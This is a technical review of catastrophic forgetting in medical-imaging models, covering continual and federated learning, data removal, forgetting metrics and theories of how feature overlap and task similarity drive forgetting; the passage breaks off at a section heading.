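# Catastrophic forgetting in medical-imaging models and the role of feature overlap

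## What forgetting is and why medical imaging is exposed to it

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is a large loss of performance on earlier data when a neural network trains on later data. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training gradually changes the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Suppose a hospital has a network that reads chest X-rays well and trains it further on images from a new scanner. The network may then read the new images well and the old ones badly. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), companies mostly avoid the problem by retraining from scratch on old and new data together. This takes a lot of computing. Hospitals often cannot do the same because privacy rules may allow access to earlier images for only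 a short period or bar it altogether, according to *Continual learning in medical image analysis* (Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), a review of the medical work.

### The first demonstrations

Training a neural network on a new task can quickly erase what it learned before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989, and French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, gives their figures. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it only on the 17 sums that contain a two. Within five learning trials on the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network answered none correctly. Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers had guessed in 1986 that new training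 would disturb old learning only mildly, because the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

The word "catastrophic" came from a comparison with people. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task and saw the same sudden collapse as with the sums. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found that another family of models also rapidly forgot well-learned items. As learning went on, these models did not get steadily better at telling studied items from unseen ones, and sometimes got worse.

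These results come from the order in which the data arrive, not from a lack of capacity in the network. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network learns both sets of examples when it trains on them mixed together.

### What a training step does to old learning

At each training step, the computer runs some examples through the network, measures the error, and uses the gradient to find which change to each weight would reduce that error fastest. It then adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. The calculation uses only those examples, so if they all come from the new hospital, it does not include the error on the old hospital's images.

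A toy example shows how training on a new image can worsen a model's score for an old one. Suppose a program scores skin lesions for melanoma by adding up one weight for each feature it detects: 0.5 for dark pigment, 0.5 for a ragged border and 0 for visible blood vessels. A melanoma from the old hospital has dark pigment and a ragged border, so it correctly scores 1. A harmless lesion from the new hospital has a ragged border and visible vessels, so it scores 0.5 when it should score 0. A training step that moves each active weight by half the error subtracts 0.25 from both the border and vessel weights, which brings the harmless lesion's score to 0. It also lowers the melanoma's score to 0.75, because both lesions have a ragged border. If the harmless lesion had shown only vessels, the melanoma's score would have stayed at 1.

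The sign of the change also matters. If the new lesion had been another melanoma, the same arithmetic would have raised the old lesion's score to 1.25, which would not change its diagnosis. Shared weights also let networks handle images they were not trained on, so, as French stresses, the same property makes networks both useful and prone to forgetting. Later learning can even improve performance on earlier tasks, an effect called positive backward transfer, though this has proved hard to achieve in deep networks.

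Real networks have millions of weights in many layers, so the damage is harder to foresee than in the toy example. French describes training as a journey through a landscape where each point is one setting of all the weights. Learning the old data ends at one point, and learning the new data moves the network to another. A short move would do little harm if the landscape were smooth, but catastrophic forgetting suggests that it has cliffs, where a tiny move destroys what the network had learned.

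### Updates, federations and removals

This problem arises in medical models in three settings. The most familiar is sequential training, which the literature mostly calls continual learning, where one model trains on a series of datasets with little or no access to the earlier ones. The training is domain-incremental when the labels stay the same but the scanner, hospital or patient population changes, for example when a model that finds tumours in one laboratory's tissue slides is then trained on slides with a different stain. It is class-incremental when new diseases, tissues or organs are added to the labels. *Addressing Imbalance for Class Incremental Learning in Medical Image Classification* (Hao, Ni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that first learns to sort retinal photographs into no, mild and moderate diabetic eye disease. Later it must add severe and proliferative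 disease and choose among all five grades.

Growing lists of labels are especially hard because the model has to separate classes that never appear together in training, as van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias explain in *Three types of incremental learning* (2022). They also describe an easier case, task-incremental learning, in which the dataset an image belongs to is always known. One can then avoid forgetting by keeping a separate network for each dataset. A hospital could do this by reading the scanner's name from the image file, but it would give up whatever the scanners have in common and would have no network ready for the next one.

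Changing domains are the most common subject of continual-learning studies in medicine, accounting for 44.4% of the work in Kumari and colleagues' survey, compared with 32.1% for growing label lists. The boundary between the two categories is not always clear. *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* uses a strict definition of the domain-incremental case, in which each label must be as common at every step as at the others. Two hospitals with different patients will seldom meet that condition.

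Federated learning is the setting in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging model weights instead of images. Each participant is a client. The standard procedure, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, a Google team that designed it for mobile phones. One round runs as follows:

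1. A central server selects some or all of the clients and sends them the current weights.
2. Each client trains the model on its own images, usually for several passes.
3. Each client sends its changed weights back, and its images stay where they are.
4. The server averages the returned weights, counting each client in proportion to its number of images, and the average becomes the starting point of the next round.

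If a hospital with 9,000 images returns the value 0.2 for some weight and a hospital with 1,000 images returns 0.6, the new value is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the small hospital has little effect on it.

McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged them. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it fitted the full training set better than either network did. This is why every round begins by giving all clients the same model. Forgetting can happen during local training, because each hospital's copy sees only that hospital's images between one average and the next, so every round contains a short stretch of sequential training.

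The remaining setting is unlearning, or removal, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The data to be removed form the forget set, and the rest of the training data form the retain set. A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone is called the retrained reference. Both *Erase at the Core* (2026) and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) treat it as the gold standard, which unlearning methods try to approximate with a fraction of the computation. In a hospital federation, the forget set can be all of one client's data, every image of one class, or the records of individual patients. *Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026), a benchmark for removal from medical federations, tests all three.

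### Two losses under one name

The crudest way to remove data is gradient ascent, which reverses the training step to increase the model's error on the forget set. If the forget set is the old melanoma from the toy case, ascent would lower the pigment and border weights, which would also change the score of every retained lesion with a ragged border. Any resulting loss of performance on retained data is called collateral loss.

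Many papers, including *Image Feature Fusion-based Federated Client Unlearning (FCU)* (Shen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), also call this loss catastrophic forgetting. The mechanism is related, since in both cases a change made for one set of images affects another through shared weights. But the two losses should be judged differently. Forgetting in the original sense is an unintended effect of learning something new, so any drop from the model's earlier performance counts against the method. A removal is meant to cause some loss, though seldom a total one.

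In Chen and Shu's experiment on blood-cell images split among 20 simulated hospitals, the right amount of forgetting left accuracy well above zero. The original model classified 48.5% of the departing hospital's images correctly. The reference model, retrained without those images, still classified 40.7% correctly because it had learned much of what it needed from the other hospitals' images. On those retained images, the reference scored 60.4%, against 64.2% for the original, so part of the drop there came from having less training data. A removal method that scored 60% on the retained images would have done almost no avoidable harm. Below, catastrophic forgetting means the loss from training on later data, and collateral loss means the side effect of removing data.

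### Measuring forgetting

The usual formula for sequential training comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. Write a(l, j) for the accuracy on dataset j after the model has trained on datasets 1 to l. Once it has trained on k datasets, the forgetting on an earlier dataset j is the best accuracy it ever had there minus the accuracy it has now:

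f(j) = max[a(1, j), …, a(k−1, j)] − a(k, j)

Average forgetting is the mean over all datasets except the latest:

F = [f(1) + … + f(k−1)] / (k − 1)

In a hypothetical example, a model trains on data from hospital A, then B, then C, and after each stage its owners test it on data from every hospital so far.

| Accuracy (%) on | after A | after B | after C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 74 | 60 |
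| Hospital B | – | 88 | 80 |
| Hospital C | – | – | 91 |

Accuracy on hospital A falls from 90% to 60% and on hospital B from 88% to 80%, so average forgetting is (30 + 8)/2 = 19 percentage points. The average excludes hospital C because the model had no further training after it.

Measuring forgetting from the best earlier value instead of the first gives a different result when performance rises before it falls. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first of four tasks goes from 70% to 80%, then 60%, then 50%. Their formula gives a loss of 30 points because it starts from the 80% peak, while an older measure starts from the initial 70% and gives 20. For segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or lesion, the calculation uses a score of how well two outlines overlap instead of accuracy.

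A model that learns nothing new also forgets nothing, so a measure of forgetting should be reported with a measure of how well the model learns new data. Chaudhry and colleagues use intransigence, which is the accuracy of a model trained on all the datasets together minus the accuracy of the model under test, both measured on the newest dataset. Methods that reduce either forgetting or intransigence tend to increase the other.

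*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) points out that the formula may count ordinary confusion between similar classes as forgetting. When "severe" is added to a list of eye-disease grades that already includes "moderate", even a model trained on all the images together will misgrade some moderate cases. If a study adds look-alike classes and reports more forgetting, part of the increase may therefore reflect a harder classification task. A low score also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In early work that French reviews, networks that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, although later work found cases in which the loss was deeper.

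### Feature space and overlap

Each layer of a network turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the space of these vectors is the feature space. In a late layer, images that the network treats alike usually lie close together. A melanoma and a harmless mole with an uneven edge and several shades of brown look much the same in a photograph, so a network that has learned to respond to edges and colours may well give them nearly the same vector. Feature overlap, or entanglement, is the degree to which two sets of data occupy the same region of this space or vary along the same directions. In the toy case, the melanoma and the harmless lesion shared the border direction, and the damage occurred along it.

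Feature overlap depends on the network as well as the images. When a network is trained long enough to tell two types of lesion apart, their feature vectors separate even though the images have not changed. Hao and colleagues argue that training can also create overlap: when a model sees many images of new classes and few of old ones, the vectors of the new classes shift until they overlap with those of the old. If so, overlap is partly a result of imbalanced training data, and a study that finds heavy forgetting and heavy overlap together does not show which caused the other.

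### Why medical imaging is thought to be sensitive

Experiments show that medical-imaging models forget. *MedPEFT-CL* (2025) trained CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes text prompts, on a series of medical datasets, and its score fell from 62.57% to 25.25% on chest X-rays and from 91.39% to 58.34% on endoscopy images. *Prompt-Aware Adaptive Elastic Weight Consolidation for Continual Learning in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a model on images of skin, heart, bowel, chest and breast, in that order, and reports forgetting rates of 47.56% for the heart and 49.32% for the chest. The chest X-rays came fourth of five, so that forgetting occurred after training on only one later dataset. These sequences jump between organs and kinds of machine, which is a harsher change than a new scanner in the same department. The results don't show whether medical models forget more than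 models trained on everyday photographs, and researchers' reasons for thinking they do vary in strength.

Most lists of the causes of forgetting in medical imaging begin with shifts between scanners and protocols. Hospitals differ in scanner make, staining, slice thickness and patient population, and Kumari and colleagues argue that moving a model from one hospital's MRI scans to another's can make it lose features it had learned. They cite measurements showing that differences between CT scanners degrade the numerical image features that some diagnostic models use. The shift itself is therefore well documented, but their review gives no experiment showing that it causes forgetting.

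Small and unbalanced datasets also expose medical imaging to forgetting. Some conditions are far more common than others, and a model may lose rare ones it learned early as it specialises in common ones that arrive later. The imbalance grows when a hospital may keep only a handful of old images. With 20 stored images of an old disease and 2,000 of a new one, the new one appears in training a hundred times as often. Hao and colleagues add a correction for this ratio to the training objective, together with a term that pushes old and new classes apart in feature space, and report better results than earlier methods on images of colon tissue, skin and eyes. These results support the role of imbalance only indirectly, because the method has several parts and the improvement may not come from correcting the imbalance.

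The evidence that visually similar classes are easier to forget is weaker than one might expect. In *ECSA*, which describes a system that answers questions about medical images, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) stress that many images look alike but differ clinically, that expert labels are scarce and that rare diseases leave few examples. They use these points to explain why models learn poorly from small samples, and they treat forgetting as a separate problem with its own remedy. The overlap claim therefore depends on an inference that classes that are hard to tell apart are also easy to forget.

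Privacy rules make forgetting harder to prevent, though they do not make the network itself more prone to it. Mixing old and new images in training prevents most forgetting, but a hospital cannot do this if it has to delete its old images or never held those of its partners. This is why so much medical research looks for substitutes. Replay mixes a few stored old examples, or artificial ones, into the new training data. Distillation trains a model to reproduce the outputs of another model, often its own earlier version, and can use new images alone.

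Erasure rights expose medical models to collateral loss in particular. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", and Chen and Shu explain that the need arises when patients withdraw consent or hospitals leave collaborations. How much erasure harms the remaining model has to be measured experimentally.

Shen and colleagues claim that in medical imaging, the data to be forgotten and the data to be kept overlap heavily in feature space, and that this "catastrophic overlap" drives the loss of performance on the kept data. French had already blamed overlapping representations for forgetting in sequential training. If Shen and colleagues are right, performance loss should rise with overlap when experimenters hold everything else fixed. The following sections test this prediction, starting with mathematical models in which overlap and performance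 loss have exact definitions.

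## What mathematical models say about feature overlap

The idea that shared features cause forgetting dates from early research on the problem. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, called forgetting "a direct consequence of the overlap of distributed representations". A representation is distributed when each input activates many units of a layer, so that different inputs use many of the same units. French contrasted such networks with a look-up table, which stores each item separately. Adding an entry to the table cannot damage an old one, but the table cannot produce an output for an item it does not contain.

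French measured the overlap between two inputs by taking the smaller of their activations at each hidden unit and averaging these values. For the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. French then reduced overlap with a procedure called activation sharpening, which raises the activation of the few most active units, lowers the others and adjusts the weights to make the change last. A network with eight hidden units learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. The time it took to relearn one of the original eleven rose and fell roughly with overlap. Relearning took an average of 330 training cycles in a standard network, 81 when the procedure sharpened one unit and 53 when it sharpened two. Sharpening four units gave almost no benefit, at 326 cycles.

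French qualified the claim after testing a larger dataset. In *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations* (1994), French trained a network to name the party of 50 members of the US Congress from their votes. The network then learned ten invented members who belonged to one party but voted with the other on six key issues. Strongly sharpened networks took longer than a standard one to relearn the original 50, even though their average overlap was low. The average was low because most units were inactive for both parties, but the representations of Democrats and Republicans shared the same few active units. French concluded that the separation between representations predicts forgetting better than average overlap does.

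Forgetting is worst when high overlap combines with a large output error on the new data, as French reported in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a workshop summary. Later models give this combination an exact mathematical form.

### The frozen-feature model

Theorists call a dataset, together with the outputs a network should give for it, a task. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, analyse a network that trains normally on one task and then freezes its features, so that only the last layer trains on the next task. They chose this simplification because forgetting in their experiments came mainly from the layers nearest the output. The network's output for an image x is a weighted sum of p features:

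f(x) = θ₁g₁(x) + θ₂g₂(x) + … + θₚgₚ(x)

Here g₁(x) to gₚ(x) are the image's feature values and θ₁ to θₚ are the last-layer weights. The effect of new training on an old image follows in three steps.

1. For a new image x′, let e(x′) be the loss gradient, which is the rate at which the loss grows as the output for x′ rises. If the loss is half the squared error, e(x′) is simply the output minus the target.
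2. A training step of size η changes each weight by −η × e(x′) × g(x′), where g(x′) is the new image's value for that weight's feature. Weights attached to features that the new image lacks do not move.
3. The old image's output changes by the sum of these weight changes, each multiplied by the old image's own value for that feature.

Adding up over all the new images gives

Δf(x) = −η × Σ Θ(x, x′) × e(x′)

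where Θ(x, x′) = g₁(x)g₁(x′) + … + gₚ(x)gₚ(x′) is the feature overlap of the two images. The lesion example from the previous section is a case of this formula. With pigment, border and vessels as the features, the old melanoma is (1, 1, 0) and the new harmless lesion is (0, 1, 1), so their overlap is 1. The harmless lesion's score was 0.5 too high and the step size was 0.5. The melanoma's score therefore changes by −0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.25, which is the fall from 1 to 0.75.

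If an old image has no overlap with any new image, every term in the sum is zero and the model's output for it cannot change, so forgetting in this model requires overlap. Ramasesh and colleagues prove more generally that the change in an old output is at most η times the product of the lengths of the overlap vector and the loss-gradient vector, so forgetting is small when either length is small.

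However, overlap is not sufficient for forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues give the example of two identical datasets, which overlap completely. Training on the second continues the training on the first, so the network forgets nothing. The terms of the sum can also cancel when some new images raise the old output and others lower it.

Similar conditions hold for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each connection carries an adjustable curve instead of a single weight, and a task may use only part of each curve. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) derives a limit on forgetting that grows with the length of curve two tasks share. If one task uses a random 20% of a curve and another a random 30%, they share 6% of it on average. Tasks that use separate parts of the curves cannot disturb each other, much as in French's look-up table.

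*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies the same reasoning to facts in language models. It represents each fact as an answer paired with a key, which is the model's internal vector for the fact's subject. The overlap between keys determines which old facts a new one disturbs. Forgetting also depends on the model's confidence in the old answer, because a small disturbance does not change an answer that leads by a wide margin. When the new facts were about random identifiers, whose keys overlap little with those of real subjects, forgetting stayed between 0 and 4 percentage points even after a million of them. Four kinds of key ranked in the same order by overlap before training as by forgetting afterwards.

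### Two tasks in a plane

The following example, which is original to this report, illustrates how overlap and error combine in a linear model with two weights. Task 1 has a single training example with features u₁ = (1, 0), and task 2 has one with features u₂ = (cos t, sin t). The angle between them is t, and their overlap is cos t, which falls from 1 at 0° to 0 at 90°. The weights start at zero, and training fits each task in turn with the smallest possible change to the weights, as gradient descent does in a linear model.

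1. Fitting the target y₁ on task 1 gives the weights (y₁, 0).
2. For task 2's example, these weights produce the output y₁ cos t, so the remaining error is y₂ − y₁ cos t.
3. Training corrects it by adding (y₂ − y₁ cos t) × u₂ to the weights, which changes the output on task 1 by (y₂ − y₁ cos t) × cos t.

The squared error on task 1 was zero after step 1. It is now

cos²t × (y₂ − y₁ cos t)²

This is the squared overlap multiplied by the squared error that the new task left to correct.

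If the tasks are compatible and the weights (1, 1) fit both, the targets are y₁ = 1 and y₂ = cos t + sin t. After training on task 1, the error on task 2 is sin t. Training on task 2 then leaves a squared error of sin²t cos²t on task 1. If the tasks conflict, with a target of +1 for task 1 and −1 for task 2, the squared error on task 1 is cos²t(1 + cos t)².

| Angle t | Overlap cos t | Error on task 1, compatible tasks | Error on task 1, conflicting tasks |
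|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.1875 | 2.61 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.46 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.56 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forgetting between compatible tasks is worst at 45° and disappears when overlap is complete, because the model has then learned everything the second task requires while training on the first. Forgetting between conflicting tasks grows steadily with overlap. The effect of overlap therefore depends on whether the two datasets require the same output from the features they share. Images of one disease from two similar scanners should resemble the compatible case. A new disease that looks like an old one but needs a different label is closer to the conflicting case.

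The same geometry applies to removal. Suppose a model correctly outputs 1 for both examples, and a removal method makes the smallest weight change that lowers the output for u₂ by d. The output for the retained example u₁ then falls by d cos t, so the collateral loss is d² cos²t. For a fixed d, this loss rises steadily with overlap, as Shen and colleagues' claim implies.

The correct reduction d depends on t, however, because a reference model trained only on u₁ would still output cos t for u₂. So d = 1 − cos t, and the collateral loss is cos²t(1 − cos t)², which is largest at 60° and zero at complete overlap. In this small model, heavy overlap does the most damage when a method removes more than retraining would. For example, reducing the output for u₂ to zero causes a loss of cos²t, which increases with overlap.

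### Task similarity and spare parameters

The effect of overlap on forgetting also depends on a model's spare capacity. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) studies linear regression on two tasks with the same labels. The second task uses the first task's data, rotated within a randomly chosen fraction α of the dimensions. The tasks are identical at α = 0, and the rotation involves every dimension at α = 1. The paper's theorem gives the expected forgetting for the worst possible first dataset, adjusted for the size of the data and the solution.

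When the model has far more parameters than the data need, forgetting is α²(1 − α)². This is zero at both extremes and peaks at 0.0625 when α = 0.5, so forgetting is greatest for tasks of intermediate similarity. The plane example helps explain the formula, because the error on task 1 there is cos²t(1 − cos t)² if both targets are +1. In a space with very many dimensions, when a fraction α of them is rotated, an input's overlap with its rotated copy is about 1 − α. Substituting 1 − α for cos t gives Goldfarb and colleagues' result.

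The pattern changes at the interpolation threshold, where the data occupy as many dimensions as the model has parameters. Forgetting is then 2α, so it rises steadily as the tasks become less similar. The second task determines every weight, so no part of the old solution can be preserved independently. At α = 1 forgetting reaches 2, twice the error of a model that always outputs zero. Spare parameters reduce this sharply: for a fully scrambled second task, the theorem gives 0.875 when the data occupy half the dimensions and about 0.12 when they occupy a tenth.

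Evron and colleagues had earlier found that forgetting in two-task regression is worst when the tasks' directions are 45° apart, which seems to conflict with the 2α result. Goldfarb and colleagues resolve the conflict by considering the effect of random rotation. In two dimensions, a randomly rotated direction is on average about 45° from the original, but in thousands of dimensions the angle is almost always close to 90°. Two tasks that look completely unrelated can therefore still overlap heavily in a small model, and a study that varies how similar images look may not vary their feature overlap by the same amount.

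Small neural networks showed a similar pattern when Goldfarb and colleagues trained them on handwritten digits and then on the same digits with a central square of pixels scrambled. In networks 400 units wide, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels across in an image 28 pixels wide. In networks 20 units wide, scrambling the whole image caused about as much forgetting as scrambling part of it.

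### Overlap between whole datasets

Real datasets vary along many feature directions, so a single angle cannot describe their overlap. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, replace it with a table of numbers. They assume a very wide network whose weights barely move in training. The features of an image are then the rates at which the network's output for it would change with each weight. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, the usual name for the overlaps between such features.) They compute the matrix in two steps:

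1. For each dataset, find its principal directions, a set of perpendicular directions along which its features vary.
2. Take the dot product of every principal direction of the old dataset with every principal direction of the new one.

From this matrix one can calculate the principal angles between the datasets. The smallest is the angle between the two most closely aligned directions, one from each dataset. If the network trains on one further dataset, forgetting is at most

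σ² × cos²(smallest angle) × R

where σ measures the old data's spread along their main direction and R depends on the error the new data leave to correct. With one example per dataset, this limit equals the formula from the plane example.

Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting increases as two tasks align. Their formula supports this only if R, the old model's error on the new data, stays the same. When the old model already predicts the new data perfectly, R is zero and so is forgetting, whatever the angle between the tasks. When a model is trained on several later datasets, one round of training can also undo the change that another made. Their definition of forgetting counts any change in the old outputs, including an improvement, so it can exaggerate the harm from overlap. The theory explains projection methods, which remove the part of each update that lies along the old data's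 feature directions.

A later theory separates overlap from agreement. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, find that forgetting of one task immediately after learning another is

2 × (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity)

Relevant-feature similarity measures the extent to which the features that determine the labels lie in the part of feature space that both tasks use. Rule similarity measures whether those features imply the same labels in both tasks. Conflict is relevant-feature similarity minus rule similarity. In the plane example with targets +1 and −1, relevant-feature similarity is (cos²t + cos⁴t)/2 and rule similarity is −cos³t. Twice the conflict is cos²t(1 + cos t)², the same error as before.

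Shan and colleagues tested the formula on pairs of tasks built from everyday photographs. They separately varied how many images the tasks shared, how many of the shared images carried informative labels, and how many of those labels flipped between tasks. Forgetting closely followed conflict, but the overall overlap of the tasks' features, calculated without the labels, did not predict forgetting. This counts against predicting forgetting from the similarity of two hospitals' images alone, because the prediction also needs the labels.

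The results change when each task has its own output layer. A network with more hidden units than training examples per task can then leave its hidden layers unchanged and forget nothing. With somewhat more examples than units, the network still forgot nothing about the first task, but if the tasks were dissimilar, it learned nothing about the second that generalized to new images.

### Longer sequences

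With more than two tasks, greater similarity can sometimes increase measured forgetting. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, derive an exact formula for linear models with random inputs. They define similarity by the distance between the ideal weights for each task, so their theory varies the agreement between tasks and leaves the overlap of the inputs to chance. For two tasks without noise, the expected forgetting is

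(n/p) × ‖w₂ − w₁‖² − r(1 − r) × ‖w₁‖²

where n is the number of examples per task, p is the number of parameters, r = 1 − n/p, and w₁ and w₂ are the ideal weights. Take n/p = 0.5 and ideal weights of length 1. If the tasks have identical ideal weights, forgetting is −0.25, so training on the second task improves the first. If the weights are perpendicular, forgetting is 0.75, and if they are opposite, it is 1.75. For two tasks, then, less similarity always means more forgetting.

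Lin and colleagues also consider four tasks in which the first two share no features with the last two. Here, making the first two less similar to each other can reduce average forgetting. A dissimilar first task leaves the model worse at the second from the start, so its performance on that task has less room to fall. The final error over all tasks still increases as tasks become less similar. By their formula, forgetting decreases in this way only when the model has fewer than about 2.6 times as many parameters as examples per task.

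Lin and colleagues also find that forgetting approaches zero as the number of parameters grows without limit. Goldfarb and colleagues object that a model in this setting has learned almost nothing that it could forget, since it predicts no better than a model that always outputs zero.

Theorists also disagree about the best order of tasks. Lin and colleagues recommend placing dissimilar tasks next to each other early in the sequence. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) finds that placing similar tasks close together reduces forgetting, both in experiments and in several of its theoretical cases. It also proves that making a later task less similar never lowers the upper limit on forgetting. This is consistent with the four-task result, because actual forgetting can fall even when the upper limit does not. Hospitals can seldom choose the order in which new scanners and diseases arrive, but the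 disagreement shows that the similarity between two datasets does not alone determine how much a model forgets when it also trains on other datasets before or after them.

### Features that change during training

Most of these results come from models with fixed features. They describe the lazy regime, in which a very wide network fits new data through tiny changes to its weights. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) derives bounds on forgetting for two-layer networks and lists the lazy regime as a limitation of the analysis. A network that adapts to a new scanner may also change its features, which would change the overlap between old and new images during training.

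*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks that learn features. As in the frozen-feature model, the change in an old output is a sum of overlaps multiplied by remaining errors. But the overlap now combines contributions from every layer and changes over time, so an overlap measured before training may not describe what happens later. The calculations for infinitely wide networks are so demanding that the researchers used only 30 images of digits for them, though they also trained ordinary networks on larger datasets.

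Those networks had a setting for how much their features change, from 0 (barely) to 1 (a great deal). On a sequence of tasks made from everyday photographs, forgetting stayed low at small values and then rose sharply. The best balance between learning and forgetting was at about 0.1. Strong feature learning helped only when the tasks were very similar. Making a network wider reduced forgetting only when it also made the features change less, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger networks forget less.

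*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) represents each feature as an arrow in a layer's feature space, which later layers read along a particular direction. New training can rotate the arrow or change its length. If the arrow turns but stays distinct from the others, later layers read along the wrong direction, and retraining them restores the lost performance. If it turns towards another feature's arrow, the two features become harder to tell apart, and later layers cannot repair this.

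A feature's allocated capacity measures how distinct it is from other features. It equals the squared dot product of the feature's arrow with itself, divided by the sum of that arrow's squared dot products with all the arrows, including itself. A feature perpendicular to all others scores 1. Two arrows of length 1 at 60° have a dot product of 0.5, so each scores 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If one arrow shrinks to half its length, its score falls to 0.5.

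In the simplified model, features that the new data never activate receive no gradient from the training error, so forgetting is least when the tasks use separate features. It is worst when both tasks use a feature that points to opposite labels, as with the conflicting tasks in the plane. These conclusions rest on strong assumptions, including a linear layer and a complete list of features known in advance.

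Masip and colleagues also identify a way that models can forget without any feature overlap. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Features used for the new data can grow back, but unused ones fade. A model could therefore lose its ability to recognize a rare disease that never appears in a new hospital's images, even if nothing in those images resembles it.

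## Experiments that vary the similarity of old and new tasks

Researchers test the theories above by training a network on one task and then on a second task, controlling how similar the two are. Most of these experiments use everyday photographs or artificial data.

### Which layers forget

Ramasesh and colleagues based their frozen-feature model on experiments with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network first learned five classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) and then the other five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with a separate output layer for each set. They also designed a test with a single output layer, using CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. The network had to name the group each image belonged to, and the classes within the group changed between tasks. For example, images labelled "aquatic mammals" showed dolphins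 in the first task and whales in the second. This resembles a change of hospital, because the labels stay the same while the images change.

In three types of network, training on the second task changed the layers nearest the output most. Two interventions connected this change to forgetting:

- **Freezing:** The researchers held the earliest layers fixed while the network learned the second task. This hardly affected accuracy on that task, so the network did not need to change those layers.
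- **Resetting:** After the second task, they returned some layers to their earlier weights. Resetting the layers nearest the output raised accuracy on the first task much more than resetting the earliest ones.

Resetting gives stronger evidence than freezing because it reverses some of the forgetting. Freezing the early layers shows only that they could have stayed unchanged.

Some of the forgetting had little to do with task similarity. A new output layer starts with random weights, and the networks forgot less when the researchers trained that layer alone for up to five passes through the data before training the rest of the network. Across roughly a tenfold range in the number of parameters, wider networks learned each task better but lost about the same percentage of their accuracy on the first task.

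### Why similar tasks can do less harm or more

Ramasesh and colleagues found that similarity between old and new classes reduced forgetting in one experiment and increased it in another. In the first, a network learned to tell apart two animals, or two objects such as a ship and a truck, and then learned another pair. It forgot less when both pairs were animals or both were objects. In the second, a network learned four classes together (deer, dog, ship and truck) and then learned to tell cats from horses. It lost more of its ability to recognise deer and dogs than ships and trucks. In one of the three network types, however, recognition of trucks declined about as much as recognition of the animals.

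The researchers attribute the difference to what the network learns in the first task. Learning only to separate ships from trucks doesn't require different features for animals and objects. The network's features for the two therefore overlap, and the less similar second task causes more forgetting. If the first task includes both animals and objects, the network learns to separate them in feature space, so later training on cats and horses causes little forgetting of ships and trucks.

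If this is right, forgetting should fall when a network learns in advance to represent the new images differently from the old ones. To test this, the researchers added a third category, "other", to the first task, using photographs from classes in neither task. The network then forgot less, although the images in the second task had not changed. This suggests that overlap in feature space matters more than visual resemblance. However, the extra category also made the network's training more varied, which may itself have reduced forgetting.

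They then varied similarity continuously by blending each new image and its label with an old image and its label. At a setting of 0.3, for example, each training example was 30% new and 70% old. Forgetting peaked at intermediate settings, and *Formalizing Forgetting* notes that later theorists derived the same peak for tasks that depend on similar features. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of overlap, because blending changes the labels as well as the images. Also, at low settings each example is mostly old data, which protects the network as replay does.

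A more direct test rotated the features of the second task away from those of the first without changing the images or labels. The network learned cars and planes, then cats and horses, and a large rotation greatly reduced forgetting. This supports the predicted effect of overlap, but only for a model with frozen features, where the result already follows from the mathematics.

Similarity also affected which classes lost the most accuracy when only part of the data changed. In a six-group version of the CIFAR-100 test, the researchers replaced the species of small and medium-sized mammals. Of the four unchanged groups, large carnivores lost the most accuracy, while electrical devices, food containers and vehicles lost less.

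### Varying overlap and agreement separately

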